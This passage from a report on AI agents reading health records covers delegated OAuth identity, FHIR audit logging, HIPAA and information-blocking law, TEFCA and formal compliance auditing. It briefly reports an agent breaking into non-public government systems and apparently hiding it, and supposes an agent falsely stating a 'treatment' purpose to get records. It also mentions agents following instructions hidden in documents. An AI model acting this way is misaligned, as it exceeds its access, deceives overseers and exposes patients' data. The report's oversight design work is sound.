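| Service accounts only | 16% |

Eighty-one percent of the organisations use delegated clinical identity, but the phrase could cover two arrangements. An agent might use a doctor's own login, as in the log above, or hold a token that names both the doctor and the agent. Brinsa's title assumes the first, which is worse. The percentages don't show how many hospitals have misleading logs.

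The survey may be unreliable. Imprivata sells Agentic Identity Management, a product that registers agents and issues them short-lived tokens, so it gains if hospitals worry about this. Brinsa found that the published method omits the response rate, the questionnaire and how the firm recruited people. The survey also found agents in production at 28% of organisations, far above the 3% in the Microsoft study of December 2025. Some of that gap may be real growth, and some probably comes from differences in the questions and respondents.

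One result is still worth taking seriously. Among the same respondents, 86% were at least fairly confident that they could fully control their agents today. Few of them are likely to be right if most of their organisations sometimes deploy AI tools that IT hasn't approved.

### The note-taker in Ontario

A Canadian case, governed by Ontario's health privacy law and not HIPAA, shows how an agent can keep a person's access after that person leaves. The facts come from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's letter to the hospital involved, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

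A physician left a hospital in June 2023, but the organiser of a recurring meeting about liver patients never removed his personal email address from the invitation. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool, on his own device. The tool found the invitation in his calendar, joined the 23 September meeting without him and recorded doctors discussing seven patients. It then emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the people on the invitation.

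Scassa writes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the doctor no longer attended the meetings, but "his AI agent did". The tool was much simpler than the agents hospitals are now buying. It made few choices of its own, and the breach didn't require anyone to break into a system.

The hospital learned of the recording from the tool's email. Of the 65 people on the list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the message or never received it, and the other 12 seemed to have left the hospital. The hospital asked the former physician to have Otter delete its copy, but he didn't reply. The Commissioner's office told the hospital that it should have asked Otter directly. It also recommended that the hospital check how it ends departing staff's access and use a virtual lobby where the host admits each participant manually.

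The lobby helps because, without it, any person or software with the meeting link could join. But a host may still admit software that appears under a familiar doctor's name, so the lobby works much better if the software has to use its own name.

### Impersonation and delegation

Identity engineers distinguish two ways software can use a person's authority. In impersonation, the software presents itself as the person, and the server can't tell them apart. In delegation, the software keeps its own identity and shows that it is acting on the person's behalf. The NIST post recommends delegation, with each agent having its own identifier and credentials tied to its operator. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, had taken the same position in its October 2025 white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*.

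The difference shows in the token. This one impersonates a hospital employee:

```
sub:    employee-207
scope:  patient/*.rs
```

This one delegates her authority to the agent:

```
sub:    employee-207
act:
  sub:  form-agent
scope:  patient/*.rs
```

`sub`, short for subject, is the person whose authority the software is using. `act`, for actor, is the software using it. The field comes from Token Exchange, an OAuth extension published in 2020, which works as follows:

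1. The employee signs in, and the hospital's authorisation server issues a token that identifies her.
2. The agent proves its own identity with a separate credential.
3. The agent's software sends both to the authorisation server and asks for a new token.
4. The server checks whether this agent may act for this employee.
5. If so, it issues a token that names both of them.

A hospital doesn't always need Token Exchange. In an ordinary SMART launch, the server can already identify which registered software received the token and which user was signed in, and it can log both if configured to do so. Token Exchange becomes useful when the agent has to pass on its authority or call a system that wasn't involved in the original login.

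Either kind of token is unsafe if anyone who holds it can use it. A thief who copies the delegated token could read Ruth's chart, and the log would show the agent and the employee instead of the thief. NIST's post points to an OAuth extension called DPoP, in which the software proves with each request that it also holds a particular private key.

### A chain of two agents

Suppose the hospital's agent needs a scanned letter read and passes the job to a document-reading agent. The second agent exchanges the token again, and the new one has an actor inside an actor:

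```
sub:      employee-207
act:
  sub:    document-agent
  act:
    sub:  form-agent
scope:    patient/DocumentReference.r
```

The outer actor is making the current request, and the inner actor passed it the job. Reading the chain from the inside outwards, a reviewer can see that the employee started the form agent, which called the document agent. Under the extension, the server considers only the employee and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the request. The earlier actor is included for information.

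In this example, the hospital's server has to enforce the narrowing of access from the whole chart to reading documents, because the extension doesn't. NIST's post mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to carry details of the original authorisation along such a chain, so that each agent gets no more authority than it needs.

The chain has a more basic weakness when the form agent fetches the letter itself and sends the text to the document agent, because the document agent never contacts the FHIR server. The server will therefore log only one of the two readers. To trace the transfer, the hospital would need the vendor's log of what its agent sent.

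### The log entries a reviewer needs

HIPAA doesn't specify what a log entry must contain. FHIR has a resource for the purpose, AuditEvent, which a server can write each time someone reads or changes a record. (FHIR uses the word `agent` for anyone or anything that took part in an event, including people.) Under the version that certified US systems use, a good entry for the opening of Ruth's summary would look like this:

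| Field | Value | What a reviewer learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `action` | `R`, for read | What happened |
| `recorded` | 2 December 2026, 10:14:03 | When |
| `outcome` | Success | Whether the server released the document |
| `agent.who`, for the software | The form agent, with a link to its version | Which program made the request |
| `agent.who`, for the person | Employee 207 | Whose authority it used |
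| `agent.requestor` | True for the employee, false for the software | Who started the task |
| `agent.policy` | The token's identifier | Which access grant allowed it |
| `purposeOfEvent` | Payment | The declared purpose |
| `source` | The hospital's FHIR server | Which system wrote the entry |
| `entity.what` | Ruth's Patient resource and the addiction summary | Whose record, and which item |
| `entity.securityLabel` | Substance use | How sensitive the item was |

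With this entry, the hospital could tell Ruth that the form agent opened the summary during payment work that employee 207 had started. It could also see that the agent had no good reason to open it.

FHIR allows only one requestor per entry, and the employee asked for a completed form, not for this document. The hospital has to choose a rule for which party to record as the requestor and apply it every time, or its reviewers will misread the entries. For a search, the `entity.query` field holds the query. A server may record the query without listing the results, and charts change, so a year later nobody may be able to say exactly what the agent received.

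The completed form needs a different record. A Provenance resource could hold the following:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| `target` | The glucose-monitor form |
| `agent.who`, as author | The form agent |
| `agent.onBehalfOf` | Employee 207 |
| `agent.who`, as verifier | Employee 207, who checked the form |
| `entity`, as source | The diagnosis, the prescription and two HbA1c results |

The server's AuditEvents record everything the agent fetched, and the Provenance lists what the vendor's software reports that it used, so a reviewer can compare the two. Here the addiction summary is in the log but not among the form's sources, which is a good reason to ask why the agent opened it. The verifier line shows that employee 207 approved the form, but she can't have checked it if she approved 200 forms in ten minutes.

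A reviewer can't tell from either resource why the agent made a request. The operator can keep the agent's instructions and stated reasons in a separate log, linked by a task number. This would help the reviewer, but the model generates the stated reasons, and they may not be the real ones. The log would also contain a lot of PHI and need the same protection as the chart.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit any of these logs. Bettelheim reports that an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia broke into non-public parts of a government network this summer and, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, appeared to try to hide what it had done. If the FHIR server writes the entries and stores them where the agent has no access, the agent can't change or delete the record of what it read there.

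The hospital also has to keep the entries long enough, but section 164.312 sets no retention period. If the hospital deletes its logs after six months, even a perfect entry won't help Ruth in December 2027.

### Work on common standards

NIST has started a project on agent identity but has not yet produced finished guidance. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out the plan in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to a user, and record what it does. Most of the standards they list already exist, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a way of issuing identities to running software.

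They ask the public about several unsettled questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. A fixed identity lets the hospital follow an agent's conduct over months, but if 50 copies of the form agent are running at once, the hospital can't tell them apart in the log. A new identity for each task distinguishes the copies but makes the long-term pattern harder to see. The hospital could record both a permanent name for the product and a new number for each task.

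Booth and colleagues also ask how to establish that an action can be traced to a human's authorisation, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, which is a general form of the buprenorphine problem.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, now offers a summary of them and still invites comments. (The page has replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.)

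This work will help with the hospital's agent sooner than with Ruth's assistant. The project starts with agents inside organisations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may cover agents that individuals use. NIST's post explains why individuals' agents are harder to handle. The hospital has little control over how Ruth's assistant identifies itself, and may not be able to tell it from her if she shares her portal password instead of connecting it through the login page. The post concludes that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure way is also the easy way.

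### The proposed Security Rule

HHS proposed changes in January 2025 that would settle some of this. The text, in HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), defines a user as a person. It covers software separately, as a "technology asset", and gives hospitals and their contractors duties for both:

| Proposed duty | Effect on the hospital's agent |
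| --- | --- |
| A unique identifier for each user and technology asset | The agent needs its own name in the system |
| Checks on the identity of both before access | The agent needs its own credential |
| Regular review of activity by persons and technology assets | Reviewers have to look at what the agent did |
| Suspension after repeated failed logins | An agent that keeps guessing gets locked out |
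| A written inventory with the version, location and person accountable for each asset | Someone at the hospital answers for the agent |
| An end to a worker's access within one hour of leaving | See below |

HHS said it would expect the inventory to include AI software that handles electronic PHI or is trained on it. It also expects an organisation's risk analysis to consider how much PHI an AI tool reads, who receives that data and who receives the output. HHS presented the risk analysis as a duty under the existing rule, so hospitals have reason not to wait for the new one.

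If the physician in Ontario had worked in the United States, the one-hour limit would have applied to him. But the limit covers a "workforce member's access", so an agent with its own identity could keep running after the employee who set it up had left. The hospital could use the inventory to find every agent for which that employee was accountable and reassign it or switch it off.

A unique identifier also doesn't show who started a task. The accountable person in the inventory might be a manager who has never heard of Ruth. The hospital would still need delegated tokens or a log that records both the user and the software.

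These changes may never take effect in this form. The HHS (2025) docket drew 4,747 comments, and ElderLawAnswers reports that more than 100 hospital and provider groups asked HHS to withdraw the proposal as too costly and rigid. HHS estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion. It has moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a long-term action. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine expect HHS to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. Separate identifiers for software seem a plausible candidate for adoption, since the current rule already refers to granting access rights to programs.

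HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms that the current rule stays in force until then. The current rule lets a hospital give its agent a separate identity and log the agent and the employee together, and a hospital that does so now will be able to answer Ruth.

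## When a record holder may refuse an agent

Once a hospital has identified the agent requesting a record, it must still decide whether to release the record. HIPAA mostly leaves that decision to the hospital, because it requires disclosure only to the patient and to HHS, and any other disclosure it allows is optional. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removes much of that freedom by prohibiting information blocking, so a hospital can break the law by refusing an authorised agent, just as it can violate HIPAA by releasing a record to an unauthorised one.

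### The duty not to block

Information blocking is a practice that is likely to interfere with, prevent or materially discourage the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless a law requires the practice or one of HHS's exceptions covers it. Nobody has to show that a patient was harmed, or even that a request failed. "Electronic health information" means roughly the electronic part of the designated record set. It excludes psychotherapy notes, so a hospital that withholds them isn't information blocking.

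The prohibition applies to health care providers, developers of certified record systems, and health information networks and exchanges, according to Crowell & Moring's *ONC Releases Final Rule on Information Blocking and Health IT Certification* (2024). It binds Ruth's hospital and the company that sells the hospital its record system. It doesn't bind her insurer, unless the insurer also runs a network or develops certified software. The maker of her assistant isn't bound either, so it could, without breaking this law, make it very hard for her to move her history to a rival product.

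The law applies a different test of knowledge to each group:

| Who refuses | What it must have known |
| --- | --- |
| A provider | That the practice was unreasonable and likely to interfere |
| A developer, network or exchange | That the practice was likely to interfere, or it should have known this |

The difference matters when a refusal rests on a mistake. If a hospital's privacy officer sincerely believes that HIPAA forbids sending records to software, the hospital probably doesn't know that its refusal is unreasonable, so the refusal isn't information blocking. If the record vendor makes the same mistake and turns off the connection for all its customers, its sincere belief is a much weaker defence, because it should have known that this would interfere with access to records.

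### The exceptions for privacy, security and infeasibility

HHS has written ten exceptions to the ban on information blocking. If a practice meets every condition of one of them, it is not information blocking. Narrowly missing an exception doesn't automatically make a practice illegal, because an investigator would still have to prove interference and knowledge, but the record holder can no longer be certain that the practice is legal. Three of the exceptions matter most for agents.

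| Exception | What it covers | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | A legal precondition, such as consent, that nobody has met; or a patient's own request not to share | The holder applies its practice consistently, and hasn't improperly encouraged the patient to refuse |
| Security | Measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of records | The measure addresses a specific risk, and the holder applies it without discrimination |
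| Infeasibility | Requests the holder can't meet, for reasons on a fixed list | The holder gives its reasons in writing within ten business days |

The privacy exception covers consent that a law requires, such as the Part 2 consent for Ruth's addiction summary, but not consent that the hospital chooses to ask for as a precaution. A hospital that required this optional consent before every disclosure could be interfering with access, even though it meant to protect patients.

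A record holder can meet the security exception with a written policy that responds to risks it has identified and follows recognised good practice. Without such a policy, it has to decide on the particular facts that the measure is necessary and that no reasonable alternative would interfere less with access. A general concern that AI agents are risky would fail that test. A refusal would probably pass if the agent had requested 40,000 charts since midnight and the holder couldn't reach its operator by telephone.

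Reasons under the infeasibility exception include uncontrollable events, such as a natural disaster, and records that the holder can't separate from those it may withhold. A holder may also refuse most third parties that want to modify records, though a hospital's own contractor can't use this reason to refuse the hospital. If Ruth's assistant asked to delete the penicillin allergy wrongly listed in her record, the hospital could refuse under this exception. A holder may also refuse when the two sides can't agree on a method of access and the requester has turned down alternatives, provided the holder doesn't already give the same access to a substantial number of similar requesters.

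A separate exception for system performance lets a record holder restrict software that is slowing its servers, but only for as long as necessary. This is the natural exception to use against an agent stuck in a loop.

### From permission to near-obligation

HIPAA and the Cures Act don't conflict directly, because a refusal that HIPAA requires can't be information blocking. But the Cures Act limits refusals in the many cases where HIPAA permits a disclosure without requiring it. Under HIPAA alone, the hospital could ignore the new specialist's request for Ruth's chart because its records office was busy, or because it hoped to keep her as a patient. With the Cures Act in force, the hospital needs an exception, or at least a reason it doesn't know to be unreasonable.

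The same change affects disclosures for payment and for the limited operations that HIPAA allows, although the minimum necessary standard still restricts how much the hospital sends. A privacy officer who was trained to treat refusal as always safe can no longer rely on that assumption.

It is hard to measure how often record holders block information. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports ONC's finding that fewer companies may now be impeding the flow of records, though some may do so frequently. This is weak evidence about how holders treat agents, because exchanges can report only the blocking they notice and are only one kind of requester.

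### Bots in the nursing homes

The main court decision on automated access concerns software much simpler than an AI agent. PointClickCare sells record systems to nursing homes. Real Time Medical Systems sells software that analyses residents' records and warns staff when someone's health is getting worse, and PointClickCare has a competing analytics business. Nursing homes gave Real Time logins to their records, and Real Time's bots used those logins to collect the data.

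PointClickCare then began showing these users CAPTCHAs, the distorted images meant to tell people from programs. Some were so distorted that people couldn't solve them either, and failed attempts locked the accounts. PointClickCare argued that the bots slowed its systems and created a security risk.

In *Real Time Medical Systems v. PointClickCare* (March 2025), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a preliminary order that stopped PointClickCare from blocking Real Time with CAPTCHAs. The Cures Act doesn't let a company sue over information blocking, so Real Time relied on Maryland's law of unfair competition. The court accepted that information blocking could count as an unfair practice under that law and found that Real Time was likely to prove it. The court wasn't persuaded that the exceptions to the information-blocking ban covered the CAPTCHAs.

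The decision helps agents, but three facts limit how far it applies. The court ruled on a temporary order, not the whole case. The nursing homes, who were the record holder's customers, wanted the bots to have the data, which won't be true of every agent. And Real Time's scripts did the same thing on each visit, so the court had no reason to consider software that decides for itself what to open.

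This case is also in some tension with good security practice. Agents shouldn't work under people's passwords, but a holder that blocks shared logins and offers no other access resembles PointClickCare. If the holder offers the agent its own credentials and equivalent access through a FHIR server, the agent's operator has little to complain about, and a security defence would be much easier to believe.

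### ONC's attempt to name AI agents

In late 2025, ONC published new FAQs on information blocking, some of which deal with access by automated technologies, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Such FAQs show how the agency interprets its rules but don't change them.

ONC published the HTI-5 proposal on 29 December 2025 (McDermott, *ASTP's HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions*). It would have expanded the definitions of "access" and "use" to cover automated means, "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems" (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). As an alternative, ONC suggested changing the definition of "exchange" as well.

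The proposal would also have narrowed the exceptions, as ONC's fact sheet explains:

- It would have removed the reason for refusing third parties that want to modify records.
- It would have revised or removed the reason for refusing when the two sides can't agree on a method.
- Holders could no longer have defended a contract as an agreed method of access if its terms were unconscionable, below the bargaining table's usual standard of choice ("take it or leave it"), or not at market rate.
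- It would have removed a special exception for TEFCA, the agreement between record networks.

ONC's reason was that record vendors and others were misusing the exceptions against competitors. McDermott's *Information Blocking Archives* describes a conference where officials made the same point more bluntly. Speakers from HHS, the Justice Department and the FTC worried about "dominant tech gatekeepers", and Jim O'Neill, a former HHS deputy secretary, wanted policy to favour innovators over "big companies with large compliance teams".

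Supporters of the change make a good argument that a clinic allowed to read a record should be able to choose the tool it uses to read it, and that a vendor selling its own agents shouldn't get to decide whether a rival's agent works. Explicit wording would also spare a small company the cost of a lawsuit like Real Time's.

The record vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), said it had raised issues with the information-blocking changes and was pleased that ONC took them seriously. The vendors' side also has a reasonable case, because an agent can send far more requests than a person, mix up two patients, or follow an instruction hidden in a document. The term "autonomous AI systems" could also cover anything from a scheduling script to an unsupervised agent.

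Most of these objections are weak against the new definitions alone. If an agent's reading counts as "access", a holder would have to justify a refusal, but it could still use the security exception against an agent that behaves dangerously. The objections are stronger against the narrower exceptions. If an agent misreads a letter and deletes a real penicillin allergy from Ruth's chart, the next doctor may prescribe the drug. Under the proposal, a hospital that wanted to stop outside agents from changing charts would have lost the exception written for that purpose and would have had to justify its refusal under another. ONC would do better to separate the two proposals and settle the rules for reading charts before the rules for changing them.

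### The law in December 2026

None of these information-blocking changes is in force. ONC's text shows that the final HTI-5 rule of October 2026 amends Parts 170 and 172 of the health department's regulations, while the information-blocking rules are in Part 171. Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification* that the agency had postponed those proposals. The EHR Association described the delay as time for "additional consideration", so ONC hasn't abandoned them.

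The definitions of "access" and "use" are those ONC adopted in 2020. "Access" is the ability or means necessary to make electronic health information available for exchange or use. "Use" is the ability for the information, once obtained, to be understood and acted upon. Neither definition mentions humans or AI.

The better reading of the current rules is that refusing an agent can be information blocking, though every exception is still available in its old, wider form. ONC's fact sheet said the proposed words would "emphasize" that the definitions include automated means, which suggests that the agency thinks they already do. The Fourth Circuit treated blocking bots as likely information blocking under the existing text. A holder could argue that ONC wouldn't have proposed the words if they changed nothing, but agencies often clarify rules, and postponing a clarification doesn't reverse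 the rule.

### TEFCA and the stated purpose

The hardest requests to judge come from strangers, and TEFCA exists partly to let strangers exchange records. It connects several national networks, each with its own members, such as hospitals, clinics and apps. Joining is voluntary. If the new specialist's clinic wants Ruth's history from places it has never dealt with, the process is roughly this:

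1. The clinic's software sends its network a query with Ruth's name, date of birth and other details, and a code for the purpose, such as treatment.
2. The network passes the query to the other networks, which pass it to members that may hold her records.
3. Each holder's software looks for a matching patient and checks the purpose code.
4. If the match is good and the purpose is one that the holder answers, the software sends the records back.

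The purpose code matters because TEFCA's members must answer certain treatment queries and patients' requests for their own records, while answers for most other purposes have been optional. Yet the holder can't see the appointment or referral behind the code. It relies on the networks to admit only suitable members, and on the members to state their purpose truthfully.

Checking every query by hand would take a lot of staff time. If a hospital received 10,000 treatment queries a month (an invented figure) and spent five minutes on each, the checks would take about 830 hours a month, the work of five people. If it trusted every query and 1% were false, it would release 100 records a month to people with no right to them. A hospital could do better by checking each unfamiliar organisation once. With 20 new organisations a month at half an hour each, that would take ten hours, though it wouldn't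 catch an organisation that is honest at first and lies later.

Agents make it easier to request records under a false purpose, because a person who wants 5,000 records can give an agent an instruction instead of sending the queries or writing a program to do it. An agent could also state a false purpose without anyone intending it. If it is collecting records for an insurance claim and finds that "payment" queries go unanswered while "treatment" queries succeed, it may start choosing "treatment". The operator should therefore set the purpose code in ordinary software that the agent can't change.

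Federal oversight of TEFCA has grown. According to JD Supra, a December 2024 rule gave ONC more direct authority, including a say in which networks may join. Olsen (2026) reported in *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* that ONC had awarded a contract to oversee the data-sharing rules as the number of records exchanged grew rapidly.

TEFCA also has its own information-blocking exception, which ONC proposed to remove. AHIMA (2024), an association of health-records professionals, explains that if the holder and the requester both take part in TEFCA, the holder may choose to answer certain requests only through TEFCA. The exception doesn't cover requests made through the standard FHIR interface, so it rarely justifies refusing an agent that uses that interface. In *HTI-5*, a commentary on the proposal, healthapiguy interpreted the planned removal as a signal that joining a federal framework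 doesn't protect a company from scrutiny over blocking.

### The Health Gorilla suit

In January 2026 Epic and health care organisations including Trinity Health, Reid Health and UMass Memorial Health sued Health Gorilla, which runs one of TEFCA's national networks, and a group of companies that had obtained records through it. The plaintiffs allege that the companies claimed to be treating patients when they weren't, collected about 300,000 records through TEFCA and an older framework called Carequality, and sold information to buyers such as lawyers looking for clients. They also allege that Health Gorilla failed to stop this.

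Health Gorilla denied the allegations. A network in its position can argue that it relies on its members' statements just as hospitals do, and that it can't see what happens in a clinic. That argument is weaker if the warning signs were obvious, for example if a tiny practice requested thousands of records from across the country and never added notes of its own.

One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, has admitted to improper record sharing, according to Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*. The admission is strong evidence that a false or misused treatment claim can get through these checks. It doesn't establish what Health Gorilla knew, and the claims against the network are allegations unless a court upholds them or the network concedes them in a settlement.

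Epic also has a commercial interest, since it runs a TEFCA network that competes with Health Gorilla's and sells agents that work inside its record system. In 2024 it stopped answering queries from some customers of Particle Health, another data company, because it doubted that they were treating patients. Particle sued under competition law, arguing that Epic wanted to protect its business, and in September 2025 a federal judge let part of the suit continue. Epic could be right about false treatment claims and still benefit commercially from cutting off the companies that make them. The exceptions therefore depend on whether a holder applies the same measure to everyone, which is easier to check than its motives.

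### An unknown agent asks for Ruth's record

Suppose an agent asks the FHIR server at Ruth's hospital for her whole chart "for treatment", and the hospital has never dealt with that agent before. Its operator might be a vendor working for her new specialist or a company that sells names to lawyers suing the maker of a diabetes drug, and the request could be identical in either case.

If the specialist's clinic is behind the request, the hospital needs a good reason to withhold anything except the addiction summary. If the lead-seller is behind it, the purpose isn't treatment, and the hospital can't release the chart without Ruth's signed authorisation. To find out which it is, the hospital may reasonably ask for:

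- the operator's legal name, and proof that it controls the credentials the agent is using;
- the name of the doctor or clinic it works for, which the hospital can confirm by calling a number it has found for itself;
- a sign that the clinic is treating Ruth or is about to, such as a referral or an appointment date;
- enough details to match the right Ruth Keller;
- a Part 2 consent, if the clinic wants the addiction summary.

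A provider's national identification number isn't enough to establish the second point, because anyone can copy one from a public directory. Confirmation from the clinic itself is better evidence. The hospital can often settle the third point without asking anyone, since it may have sent the referral itself.

The hospital shouldn't demand a justification for each document, because treatment requests are exempt from the minimum necessary standard. It also shouldn't insist on inspecting the agent's model. It couldn't check an unknown agent against a federal label, because the labelling requirement never covered outside agents of this kind. That requirement made certified record software give users 31 facts about its predictive tools, including who built and funded them, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that HTI-5 removes it.

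The hospital can quickly settle a real doubt by telephoning Ruth. If she has never heard of the clinic, the hospital has good grounds to refuse. If she says she doesn't want the clinic to have her chart, the privacy exception lets the hospital respect that. But the hospital shouldn't steer her by telling her that outside AI is dangerous while its own agents read the same chart. It also shouldn't hold up every treatment request until the patient answers the telephone, because she might be unconscious in an emergency department.

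The hospital's next step decides whether its caution becomes blocking:

| What the hospital does | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| Asks the questions above, and sends the chart the same day once the clinic confirms | Reasonable verification |
| Sends the chart without the addiction summary, because it has no Part 2 consent | Covered by the privacy exception |
| Limits the agent's requests per minute, as it does for all software | Probably covered, if the limit is no stricter than its servers need |
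| Refuses because the clinic can't be found and the operator won't name it | Lawful, since HIPAA doesn't let it release the chart |
| Demands a long security review, then leaves the completed forms unread for three months | Probably blocking, once staff know the delay is unreasonable |
| Refuses all outside agents, while its record vendor's own agents read the same data | Hard to defend, especially for the vendor |

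The last row is the most likely to cause disputes. A hospital might say that it has tested its vendor's agents and knows nothing about the others. That justifies testing the others, or letting them start with narrow access and a short-lived token, but not banning them permanently, because these measures are reasonable and interfere less. A brief ban after a real attack would be justified, as long as the hospital set a date to review it.

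The clinic's vendor might also keep patient data for longer than Ruth's hospital would like. The clinic is responsible for its vendor, so the hospital normally can't withhold a patient's chart from her doctor just because it would have chosen a different vendor. It would need evidence of a specific danger, such as an unfixed breach at the vendor.

These judgements are harder when time is short. The specialist may need Ruth's insulin doses this afternoon, while the hospital's privacy officer is at lunch and the agent repeats its request every few seconds. A hospital can handle this fairly if it has written down its questions, named someone to answer them and set a deadline. It could even send the diabetes records as soon as the clinic confirms the appointment, and hold the rest, including the most sensitive documents, until someone has reviewed the request properly.

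## Checking compliance by machine

A privacy officer can investigate one unfamiliar request, but a hospital's agents may read records and send messages thousands of times a day, so software has to do most of the checking. It can block a violation before it happens or find one afterwards in the logs. Much of HIPAA can be checked this way because it consists of rules about who may send what information to whom. The rest depends on terms such as "reasonable" and "necessary", which have no fixed definition that a program can apply.

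### Privacy as a set of flows

Most attempts to turn HIPAA into logic start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this theory, sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information comes from. A patient who tells her doctor about an addiction hasn't agreed to tell her employer. Five facts describe each flow of information, shown here for one item on Ruth's form:

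| Fact | In Ruth's case |
| --- | --- |
| Sender | The hospital |
| Recipient | Her insurer |
| Subject | Ruth |
| Type of information | An HbA1c result |
| Transmission principle, meaning the condition on the flow | For payment, and no more than the form needs |

Changing one fact can change the verdict. If the recipient were Ruth's employer, the same result would need her signed authorisation.

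In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) expressed part of the theory in formal logic. Positive norms allow a flow of information and negative norms forbid one. Norms can also refer to time, so a disclosure can depend on an earlier consent or create a later duty. They found that the logic could express many of the privacy notions in HIPAA, and showed that standard procedures could settle several questions about compliance.

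Other researchers then encoded the law itself. In 2009, Lam, Mitchell and Sundaram formalised HIPAA for a medical messaging system. In 2010, a group that included Deepak Garg, Limin Jia and Anupam Datta used a logic called PrivacyLFP to express all 84 of HIPAA's clauses on transmitting information.

### One clause as a formal rule

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) gives a simplified disclosure rule based on that encoding, under which a hospital may send a patient's PHI only to her doctor for treatment, or with her earlier consent. The version below adds a last line for Ruth's form, covering payment and the minimum necessary limit.

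```
if    send(p1, p2, m)  and  purp(m, u)
      and  tagged(m, q, t)  and  attr_in(t, PHI)
then  ( inrole(p2, doctor of q)  and  purp_in(u, treatment) )
  or  ( earlier: consents(q, p1 sends t to p2) )
  or  ( purp_in(u, payment)  and  needed(t, u) )
```

Here `p1` sends message `m` to `p2` for purpose `u`, and the message carries item `t` about patient `q`. A program can decide some of the terms but not others:

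| Term | What it means | Who can decide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `send` | The message went from `p1` to `p2` | A machine, from the log |
| `purp` | The message has a purpose label | A machine, though the label may be false |
| `tagged` | The message has a tag for this item and patient | A machine, though the tag may be wrong |
| `attr_in` | The item is a kind of PHI | A machine, from a fixed list |
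| `inrole` | The recipient is the patient's doctor | A machine, from the hospital's directory |
| `consents` | The patient agreed earlier | A machine, if the hospital stores consents as data |
| `purp_in` | The stated purpose counts as treatment or payment | A person, unless the hospital allows only a fixed list of purposes |
| `needed` | The purpose requires this item | A person |

Suppose the hospital's agent sends the insurer Ruth's form with her addiction summary attached. The first option fails because the insurer isn't her doctor, and the second fails because the log contains no consent. The hospital's software labels the message "payment" from a fixed list, so the only question left is whether the form needed the addiction summary. The privacy officer can answer that in seconds, or a program can if the hospital has already listed the four items this form needs.

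A second rule could forbid sending anything labelled as substance use to an insurer without a Part 2 consent that covers payment. A program can check every condition in that rule, so it could block the message before it was sent if the hospital had labelled the summary correctly. The program would not need any information about glucose monitors.

### Auditing an incomplete log

Real logs have gaps. A consent form may exist only on paper in a clinic's filing cabinet, or an agent may have passed a letter to another company's agent without the hospital's server recording it. A program that treats every missing fact as false will flag people for violations they didn't commit.

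Garg and his co-authors solve this by marking each term true, false or unknown. Their algorithm takes a rule and a log, decides every part of the rule it can from the log, and returns a shorter rule containing only the undecided parts. When more information arrives, the auditor runs the algorithm again on the shorter rule. They proved that the procedure always finishes, and that any later log satisfies the shorter rule exactly when it satisfies the original.

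The same method handles deadlines. Under the November 2026 rule, the hospital must answer Ruth's access request as soon as practicable and within 15 days. If the hospital hasn't replied by day three, the program can't yet determine whether the hospital has complied. If there is still no reply or extension letter on day 16, it can report a violation. A person must still judge whether a reply on day 14 came "as soon as practicable."

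Garg and colleagues designed the algorithm for audits after the event. It can also check each action as it happens, but only if it has the complete past log and the rule contains no judgement terms or future duties. Few rules meet that description, though the one about substance-use labels does.

They also counted how much of HIPAA's disclosure law a program could decide. The 84 clauses contain 881 basic terms.

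| Kind of term | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine can decide it from the log | 303 | 34% |
| A machine could decide it after some design work, such as standard message formats | 402 | 46% |
| A person has to decide it | 176 | 20% |

With that design work, a program could fully decide 17 clauses, at least 80% of the terms in another 24, and none of the terms in six others.

The 80% total is encouraging, but it comes from reading the formulas, and the researchers had no hospital log to test it on. A hospital may use some clauses far more often than others, so the share in practice may differ. A standard format lets a program read a tag saying that a message contains no addiction history, but someone still has to read the message and judge whether the tag applies. If the agent writes its own tags, the program relies on the agent to have tagged the message correctly. The 84 clauses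 also cover transmission, so they are little help when a hospital's own agent reads too much but sends nothing.

Purpose is the hardest of these terms to check, and scopes can't express it either. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) offers a partial solution. The auditor builds a model of how much each action in a task contributes to the purpose, and an algorithm checks whether the logged actions could belong to a best plan for achieving it. Opening Ruth's addiction summary doesn't help complete a form about a glucose monitor, so the algorithm would report a mismatch because doing nothing would have been better. But the auditor has to build the model first, and a crude one would also flag an agent that sensibly opened two unhelpful letters before finding the right one.

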